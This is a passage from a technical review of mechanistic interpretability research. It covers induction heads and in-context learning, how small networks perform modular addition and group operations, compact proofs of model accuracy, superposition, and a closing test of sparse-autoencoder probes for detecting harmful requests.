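If skip-trigrams worked independently, the evidence for "T" over "F" would be the sum of a number for the first letter and a number for the second, plus a constant that can be absorbed into either. Getting all four strings right would require

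$$a_A + b_C > 0, \quad a_B + b_D > 0, \quad a_A + b_D < 0, \quad a_B + b_C < 0$$

The first two conditions imply that all four numbers add up to more than zero, and the last two imply that they add up to less. No set of skip-trigrams can therefore do the task. Yet a one-layer transformer can do it with two heads, which attend from "Q" as follows:

| Letter | First head's attention score | First head's effect | Second head's attention score | Second head's effect |
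|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very low | None | Very high | None |
| B | Very high | None | Very low | None |
| C | Middling | Favours T | Middling | Favours F |
| D | Middling | Favours F | Middling | Favours T |

When the string starts with "B", the first head puts all its attention on "B" and contributes nothing, while the second attends to the next letter. When the string starts with "A", the heads swap roles. Only one of the two effects of "C" operates at a time, although adding up the entries for "C" would suggest that they cancel out.

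The tables are still correct. Elhage and colleagues mention that each attention weight depends on all the tokens a head could attend to, because the weights must add up to one, so skip-trigrams can be thought of as competing for attention. This makes the description more accurate but harder to use. For example, a head might make related nouns more likely in news articles but not in computer code, where it attends to Python keywords instead, and the entries for the nouns would not show this. In informal tests, a collection of word pairs and skip-trigrams described a trained one-layer language model only moderately well.

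Training can also find solutions that skip-trigrams cannot express. In one task, a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. A one-layer, attention-only transformer with two heads learned a symbolic version of this task perfectly. GPT-2 small, which was trained on ordinary text, uses several kinds of heads over multiple steps for the same task, so knowing the two-head model's solution would not have revealed GPT-2's.

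### What single heads can hide

Bracket matching raises a more general problem. To check a string such as "([])", a programmer would normally use a stack, a list of the brackets still open, because the most recently opened bracket must close first. A researcher might naturally look for an attention head that attends from each closing bracket to its partner, and treat such a head as evidence that the model had learned to use a stack.

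However, a transformer can also solve the task with attention patterns unlike a stack. Researchers have proved this mathematically and found that ordinary training produces very different solutions, including some that score almost perfectly on strings like those in the training data. One layer's attention pattern can even be nearly random while the network still gives the right answers. We therefore cannot conclude from an unreadable pattern that a model lacks a simple rule, or from a stack-like pattern alone that it relies on a stack.

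Weight matrices can be misleading in a similar way. Setting some weights to zero in a large enough transformer with random weights can leave a network that closely approximates any given smaller transformer. Inspecting one matrix may therefore not be enough to tell what the whole network computes.

This is a bigger problem for methods that interpret one head or matrix at a time than for the explanation of induction heads. Elhage and colleagues followed the calculation through both layers and warned that looking only at attention patterns would lead to misunderstanding the previous-token head. The heads' combined behavior was then tested with random repeated tokens and with Scherlis's replacements.

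### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to predict the rest. They studied 34 transformers, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. To measure in-context learning, they took a model's average loss at the 50th token of a text and subtracted its loss at the 500th. (Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token.)

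In every model with more than one layer, this score rose abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A score of 0.4 means a typical correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training curve showed a bump. Olsson and colleagues call this a phase change. The one-layer model formed no induction heads, and its score did not jump.

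The predictions changed as one would expect if induction heads were responsible. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things that happen together need not be cause and effect, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction easier. They let each head mix the key at every position with the key from the position before:

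$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \left(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\right) k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\alpha$, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps the proportion between 0 and 1. A single head can then match the previous token without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models also showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it sooner. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the jump in small models, though larger ones might also use other mechanisms.

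The strongest evidence came from removing heads one at a time. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads, and removing most other heads actually raised the score. Olsson and colleagues did not run these ablations on their large models, where each one costs more and there are more heads to test. They graded their evidence accordingly:

| Claim | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
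|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models may be weaker than "medium". Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that larger models have room for other combinations of heads, which might form in the same period and account for more of the improvement.

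Olsson and colleagues also changed the definition of an induction head. Tracing the weights was too difficult in models with MLP layers, so they identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's predicted probability. They saw signs that some heads in GPT-2 do this by a different mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it. These heads behave like those in the two-layer models, but the original explanation would not accurately describe how they work.

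Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model also do more than copy. One helps to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in the other language that should be translated next. Another can match patterns such as a month followed by an animal. At "January bird" it attends mainly to "April fish" rather than "grey bird", even though the latter contains the same animal. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions. Olsson and colleagues present these as selected examples. They make it plausible that induction heads account for much of the in-context learning in large models, but they don't measure how much.

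Later experiments used simpler data to study how induction heads form. In a Markov chain, each symbol depends only on the one before it, so a model can predict the next symbol by counting which ones followed the current symbol earlier. *Attention with Markov* reports that transformers with at least two layers consistently learn to do this with induction heads. One-layer models cannot, and often get stuck predicting from the overall frequency of each symbol. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, models pass through a similar stage before they switch abruptly to counting pairs of adjacent symbols. The experiments suggest that learning the simpler method delays learning the better one. This might explain sudden changes in training, though text is far more varied than a Markov chain.

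### Learning a task from examples

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) noted in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that researchers had robust evidence for induction heads but knew relatively little about how they vary and emerge. It was also unclear what Olsson and colleagues' score measured. After the phase change, the score was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, although larger models are generally much better at learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

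Yin and Steinhardt tested this few-shot learning directly in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs compactly represent a task. For example, if a prompt contains pairs of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", these outputs might represent something like "give the opposite". Adding the heads' average output to the model's calculation can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

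To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt took prompts with ten examples and shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They did this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads for induction and the top 2% for function vectors did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%.

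Heads with high induction scores also tended to have fairly high function vector scores, and vice versa, which could make an ablation misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell by more than when they removed random heads. When they repeated the test but spared the top function vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters fell by about as much as when they removed random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head were about equally important.

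On the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, however, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. The original finding that induction heads help models predict later tokens therefore holds in larger models, but it is poor evidence for the broader conclusion many readers drew, that these heads are responsible for few-shot learning.

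A function vector is also harder to reason with than an induction head. A person can work out an answer by following the induction head's rule, "find the last A and copy what came next". If they know that a head passes on "give the opposite", they know which task the model is doing, but not how it recognised the task from the examples or how later layers find the opposite of a particular word.

The two mechanisms may still be related. In the Pythia models, a family whose developers saved copies throughout training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that came to carry function vectors had first behaved like induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise at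 about the time induction heads appeared, which fits this idea. However, some function vector heads never went through an induction stage, so the idea can't explain all of them. Researchers could test it by removing induction heads during training and seeing whether function vector heads still develop.

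## Networks trained on modular addition, and how to measure an explanation of them

Small networks trained on modular addition include an MLP layer, which the attention-only language models lacked. Researchers can also check these networks on every possible input, whereas nobody can list the right next token for every text.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 should give 37. The network reads three tokens (the two numbers and an equals sign) and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Every number is a separate token with its own embedding, so nothing in the input shows that 51 comes after 50. The network has to learn this from the sums.

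The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but still did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

### Numbers as angles

The trained network adds numbers much as a clock adds hours. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the hand passes twelve and starts again. The network similarly places its numbers around a circle and adds their angles, in three steps:

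1. The embedding table converts the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the cosines and sines of the angles $wa$ and $wb$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$. The frequency $k$ is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these values into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using the identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

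$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. The output matrices compare the total angle with the angle of each possible answer $c$:

$$\text{score}(c) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc) = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, which happens only for the right answer.

Suppose the modulus is 7, the frequency is 1 and the sum is 3 + 5. The angle for 3 is about 154°, and the angle for 5 is about 257°. They add up to 411°, which is one full turn plus 51°, the angle for 1. The scores are:

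| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

With a modulus of 113, neighbouring numbers are about 3° apart. The right answer still scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.9985, so a single wave separates them by only about 0.0015. A higher frequency lowers the neighbours' scores but brings other answers close to 1. At frequency 14, the neighbours score 0.71, but the answers eight places away score 0.9985, because eight steps make almost one full turn.

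The network gets around this by adding up several waves that all peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its immediate neighbours about −2. The next-highest scores, about 2.6, would go to the answers 16 places away.

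### What the ablations showed

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the network's embeddings, attention patterns and neurons all had repeating, wave-like patterns. The algorithm's formula, with the five frequencies, accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores. To check that the network depended on these waves, they replaced or removed parts of it and measured the loss on unseen pairs:

| Change to the network | Loss |
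|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the parts of the scores at the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP layer that carry the five cosines and sines | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.73, so the network did worse than chance without the ten directions. The improvements in the third and fourth rows make little practical difference because the loss was already tiny, but they suggest that what the explanation leaves out is mostly noise.

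### Gradual progress behind a sudden jump

Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to track how the algorithm developed during training. They measured how well the network did using only its five key frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. Removing them should hurt performance if the network adds angles, but not if it has memorised its answers.

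During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the key frequencies. Over the next 8,000, it relied on them increasingly, but its accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. The algorithm was therefore in place well before it could be detected from the test results.

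Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights during training. Weight decay favours adding angles because this takes smaller weights than memorising thousands of answers. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar restraint. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, later researchers described grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Their account correctly predicted two variants of grokking.

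Researchers can calculate these measures only after finding the key frequencies, which requires analysing the finished network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

### A second algorithm for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two versions of a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 59. One version was standard, and the other gave every position the same attention regardless of the input, so its attention layer could do little more than average the two numbers' vectors. Both learned to add and arranged the numbers in circles.

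The standard transformer used the algorithm described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The Clock has to multiply values from one input by values from the other. Attention makes this possible because the attention weights depend on the inputs and multiply the value vectors. With fixed weights, the second network used a different algorithm, the Pizza. It finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre, so the network can work out the answer from the direction of that line. Its score for answer $c$ is

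$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first gets smaller as the two numbers get further apart on the circle, because their midpoint moves towards the centre. With modulus 7 and frequency 1, four sums with the same answer show the difference:

| Sum | Clock: lead of the right answer over its neighbours | Pizza: lead of the right answer over its neighbours |
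|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 = 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 3 + 5 = 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 2 + 6 = 1 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

A person who knows this can predict that a Pizza network will have trouble adding two numbers on opposite sides of its circle. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by removing all but one of the network's circles. Its accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between the inputs, and to 32.8% overall. With three circles, overall accuracy was 91.4%, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are often closer together on another. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs.

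It would have been easy to mistake the Pizza for the Clock, because both networks have circular embeddings and the Clock's formula accounted for about 75% of the variance in the scores that the Pizza network produced from one circle. The Pizza's formula accounted for 99%. The scores of the whole network are even more misleading. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explain that Pizza networks add waves at twice each key frequency to make up for their weak cases, which makes their final scores look more like the Clock's.

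Zhong and colleagues also trained networks partway between the two designs, and found a sharp switch from one algorithm to the other. Wider networks needed more of the standard attention before they used the Clock. But many networks may have used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks passed a strict test for circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the embeddings lay along a line or a complicated three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study.

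The Clock and the Pizza may still be two versions of one idea. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, a way to identify a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, such as every eighth number for frequency 14 in the earlier example, and only the right answer belongs to every set. This description covers both networks and is easier to remember than either formula, but a reader could not predict from it that opposite numbers cause trouble for only one of them.

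### Two explanations of the same networks

Researchers can also disagree about networks with the same design, trained in the same way on the same task. The numbers in modular addition form what mathematicians call a group, a set with a rule for combining any two members to get a member of the same set (along with a few other properties). The 120 ways of rearranging five cards also form a group, because doing one rearrangement after another always produces one of the 120. Unlike in addition, the order can change the result.

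In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements. They concluded that the networks convert each rearrangement into a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and compare the result with the matrix for each possible answer. Mathematicians call this conversion a representation. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method is the Clock.

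The rearrangements of five cards have six basic representations besides a trivial one. In the main network, two of these accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and scores built from those two alone gave a 70% lower loss on unseen pairs. Other networks used different sets of representations. Chughtai and colleagues take this as evidence that networks share general principles, but that which circuits they learn is somewhat arbitrary.

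*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated these experiments and reached a different conclusion. In its account, a typical neuron helps test one simple fact, such as whether the combined rearrangement puts a certain card in a certain place. The neuron adds a number that depends on the first rearrangement to a number that depends on the second. Each can be 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and they sum to zero if and only if the card ends up in that place. If the total is positive, the neuron is active and the network favours answers that put the card elsewhere. A second neuron responds to negative totals. Five cards and five places give 25 such facts, which together identify the answer.

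Mathematicians call the set of rearrangements that share such a property a coset. The coset account is easier to picture than matrix multiplication, and Stander and colleagues supported it with causal experiments. But they warned that even for a task this simple, it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident in an interpretation.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both groups had correctly described properties of individual neurons, but neither had precisely explained how the neurons work together. In their main example, the network learns five evenly spaced arrows in a four-dimensional space. The matrix for each rearrangement moves the arrows into one another's places, just as the rearrangement moves the cards. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of arrows, so a full circuit needs at least 25 neurons.

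This explains both earlier findings. A neuron's weights come from a single representation because that representation's matrices move the arrows. The weights are constant on each coset because all the rearrangements in a coset send a given arrow to the same place. The new account also explains why networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The less common one needs at least ten arrows, and therefore 100 neurons.

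Wu and colleagues also repeated the causal experiments that supported the coset account on a network for which they knew the account could not be true. The results again favored it. An explanation can therefore pass such experiments without being right, and the field needs a stricter test.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed using an explanation of a network to prove that it gets at least a certain percentage of inputs right. The most obvious proof is to run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding. A good explanation should let the proof skip most of this work. The proof has to assume the worst about anything the network does that the explanation doesn't cover, so a poor explanation can lower the guaranteed percentage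 but can't make the guarantee false.

They tried this on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP layer, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. The head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer. For example, if the input is 10, 62, 20 and 63, then 63 gets about 77% of the attention, 62 gets about 23%, and the others get almost none.

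There are about 17 million possible inputs. The first shortcut relies on the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. If the network gives the right answer for certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right for the more varied inputs that combine them. Further shortcuts avoid checking most combinations and use the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies, including these:

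| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Avoid most combinations of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| Use a cheaper limit on the errors this causes | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

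The last column roughly counts the values that the explanation does not determine and that the proof must take from the network. Checking only the simpler inputs makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further lowers the guarantee quickly, because the simplified description is not quite true of the network. The guarantees also tended to be higher for networks that matched the description more closely, which suggests that the method measures faithfulness. However, in the family of proofs with the clearest trend, the closeness of the match explained only about 41% of the variation.

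A correct explanation can still yield a low guarantee. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix behind the attention scores separately, the resulting errors were small, but the proof had to assume that they combined in the worst possible way, which made its guarantee worthless. The researchers suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why small errors in a network don't build up. This is a serious problem for larger models, which have many more layers where errors could combine.

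Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 of the card-rearranging networks. Using the coset account, the minimum accuracy they could prove was 0% for every network. Using their own account, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. They could prove nothing for about half of the networks, and on closer inspection, many of these did not fit their account. They do not claim to have refuted the coset account, since they had to convert it into a proof themselves and may have made the worst-case assumptions too pessimistic.

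The same standard exposed a gap in the explanations of modular addition. Nanda and colleagues, and Zhong and colleagues, had described the waves that enter and leave the MLP layer, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Checking the layer still meant trying every input. Yip and colleagues discovered that in a Pizza network each neuron calculates the area of a thin rectangle. Together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

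$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\left(0, \cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right) \cos(wc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

$\phi$ is a neuron's phase, which determines where its wave peaks. The formula requires a neuron's output phase to be twice its input phase, which was almost exactly true in the network they studied most closely. The phases were also spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the rectangles covered the whole curve. They report that the same account holds for another 150 networks. The account let them bound the layer's error without trying every input, although they required only that the bound be smaller than the quantity the layer was supposed to calculate.

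### Short proofs and intelligible explanations

A compact proof measures how much of a network's calculation an explanation lets someone skip. This rules out a printout of the weights, which lets them skip nothing, and a readable but false explanation, which guarantees little or nothing about the network's behavior. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

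Neither of these is the same as intelligibility, because intelligibility in de Regt's sense depends on the reader's skills, and a proof has the same length for everybody. Most people would find the coset account easier to follow than arrows in four dimensions, but it led to much worse proofs. The proofs consist of millions of arithmetic steps that only a computer will check. An explanation that uses what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts might also allow a very short proof, even if nobody could understand the explanation.

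The explanation of the maximum-finding network is intelligible because a person can use it to make predictions. If the head attends to the largest number and copies it, its attention will be least concentrated on that number when the input contains several copies of the number just below it. With 62, 62, 62 and 63, only about 53% of the attention goes to 63. Gross and colleagues also found that copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, so a reader can expect mistakes when all four numbers are that small. They concede that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insights. The proofs are useful for checking that a readable description is also close to the truth.

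### Whether language models add in the same way

A language model has to do ordinary addition, and adding numbers on a circle gives only part of the answer. On a circle of 100 numbers, 67 + 58 comes to 25, so the model would need another way to work out that the total is more than 100. It also learns arithmetic from varied text rather than from a complete set of sums.

Researchers have come to different conclusions about how language models do arithmetic. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that they use a trigonometric method like the one in the toy networks. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) attributes their arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics", narrow rules that each help with some problems. For example, one neuron in layer 30 has two labels, one for results between 4 and 6 and another for results that match the pattern "005". The three numbers it promotes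 most strongly, "5", "005" and "05", fit these labels well. The next two, "948" and "891", do not, so even a narrow rule may be an incomplete description of one neuron.

The two views may be closer than they sound. A neuron that responds to every total ending in 5 follows a simple rule, and its activity also repeats every ten numbers, like a wave. A network can also use both lookup tables and trigonometry. Chughtai and colleagues describe the embeddings in their networks as memorised lookup tables, which supply the matrices that the rest of the network multiplies.

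Researchers could help decide between them by changing the angle that represents one input and checking whether the answer changes by the corresponding amount. If the model adds angles, the answer should change by that amount for many different sums. If the model relies on separate rules, the answer would probably change as predicted for some sums but not for others.

Research on transformers trained to do ordinary addition gives some reason to doubt that they learn one neat algorithm. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits each. People start with the units because they need to know what to carry. The transformers learned the leading digit of the total first and the units last, even when they had to write the units first.

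Zhao and colleagues explain this by how well each digit of an input predicts the total. A number with a high leading digit makes a high total more likely. The units digit of one number doesn't help predict the units digit of the total, because the other three numbers could change it to anything. The network therefore learns the easier leading-digit pattern first, which then helps it learn the lower digits. When they replaced the thousands digit of every answer with a random one, accuracy on most of the lower digits stayed close to chance even after hundreds of thousands of training steps.

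Learning several partial skills at once can also cause strange errors. When Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to sort numbers, the outputs sometimes combined digits from different inputs, so that 4661 and 6252 might become 4662 and 6251. They report similar problems in modern language models, and found that larger models did not solve them. These errors fit a collection of competing rules better than a single algorithm. However, they studied the models' behaviour and training, not their circuits, so their results don't show whether a language model that adds correctly uses angles, separate rules or both.

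## The toy model of superposition and the features researchers went on to seek

The modular-addition networks had to represent only a handful of waves, but a language model has to represent names, places, grammatical roles and much else, probably many more features than it has neurons. This could explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, like the one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggested that networks store their extra features as overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. They tested the idea by training very small networks to store invented features.

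### Five features in two dimensions

The input to their toy model is a list of $n$ numbers. Each number represents one feature, such as a horizontal edge in an image or a mention of a particular person in a text. It is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then tries to rebuild the original:

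$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a bias, a fixed number added to each output. Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature in the smaller space. Training minimises the total error

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error in feature $i$ costs.

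Elhage and colleagues gave the model five features of varying importance and only two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the model stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

To see how the pentagon works, suppose that each direction is an arrow of length 1 and that neighbouring arrows are 72° apart. The overlap between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for the others. A bias of −0.309 exactly cancels the overlap between neighbours. If the features are A to E in order around the pentagon, and each active one has a value of 1, the model's outputs are:

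| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A is active alone, the model outputs 0.69 for A and nothing for the other features. When A and C are both active, each lowers the other's score by 0.809, and the bias pushes both scores below zero. B lies between them and gains 0.309 from each, enough to stay above zero after the bias, so the model outputs B, which is inactive, and misses A and C.

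Trained models lengthen the arrows to make up for the bias. If the arrows are about 1.2 long and the bias is −0.45, a single feature with a value of 1 comes back as exactly 1. But A and C still cancel each other, and the false B rises to 0.45.

### When overlap is worth the errors

The pentagon works badly only when certain features occur together, which is rare if the features are sparse. If each of the five features is active 10% of the time, about 33% of inputs contain exactly one active feature and 8% contain two or more. If each is active 1% of the time, these figures fall to 4.8% and 0.1%. The model also does not confuse neighbouring features, which make up half of the possible pairs.

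The trade-off is easiest to calculate for two equally important features that must share one dimension. The model can keep one and always output the average value of the other, or it can store them in opposite directions and fail only when both are active. If each is active with probability $p$, the average errors are

$$\text{keep one: } \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4} \qquad\qquad \text{store both: } \frac{p^2}{3}$$

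Storing both features gives about one-ninth the error of storing only one at $p = 0.1$, but four times the error at $p = 1$. The errors are equal at $p = 4/7$, where the better choice switches abruptly. Elhage and colleagues found sudden changes like this in both their mathematical analysis and their trained models. Without the ReLU, every overlap would count as an error, and the model would never gain by storing more features than it has dimensions.

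Elhage and colleagues gave a model 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and the features formed triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and other regular shapes. They thought these patterns seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly specific to the toy model.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also tests whether networks can calculate with overlapping features. A network can compute the absolute value of one number with two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values. Given 100 numbers and only 40 neurons, the networks used superposition when the inputs were sparse enough, and still approximated the absolute values usefully. Many of their neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from one feature, while its weaker activations would come from a mixture.

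Researchers had already seen this pattern in real language models, which is some evidence that the toy model describes something general. The pattern also suggests another way a label based on a neuron's strongest activations could mislead. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to large networks, but were much less sure that the geometric shapes would.

### From neurons to learned directions

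If language models use superposition, a catalogue of their neurons describes the wrong units. Elhage and colleagues considered training models without superposition, finding the overlapping directions after training, or combining the two. In their toy models, a penalty on the activations easily removed superposition but increased the error, and they expected a large loss of performance in a competitive language model. Much of the field chose to look for the directions after training.

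The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. It takes an activation vector $a$ from a language model, converts it into a much longer list of feature values $f$, and uses that list to rebuild the original:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\,a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d\,f + b_d$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second keeps most of the feature values at zero. The columns of $W_d$ form a dictionary of directions, and the autoencoder represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. The autoencoder roughly reverses the toy model, which compresses many sparse features into a few dimensions.

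Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. According to the blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, the transformer had 512 neurons and the dictionaries had about 2,000 to 100,000 features. One feature responded to Hebrew and another to base64, a way of writing computer data as text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported similar success.

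Researchers soon applied the method to much larger models. Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million features and speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more to find. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), features of this kind support causal explanations of how language models write poems and answer basic questions. These results answer part of the charge that interpretability researchers settle for neurons, but they do not establish that the dictionaries contain the features the models actually use.

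### A practical test

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders against simpler methods at detecting harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model with 9 billion parameters. The standard method is a linear probe, which learns a single direction in the activations from labelled examples. They compared it with probes that could use only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. If those features matched the model's own concepts, the restricted probes should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns, and so should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

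The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests with jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's refusals. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. A separate test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. No single autoencoder feature could properly separate harmful from harmless prompts, even in the training data. Probes using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

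Part of the problem was that the autoencoder's reconstructions lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on them instead of the original activations, its score fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts but by only about 0.002 on familiar ones. A standard test on familiar prompts can therefore miss the loss of information that a probe needs for unfamiliar ones.

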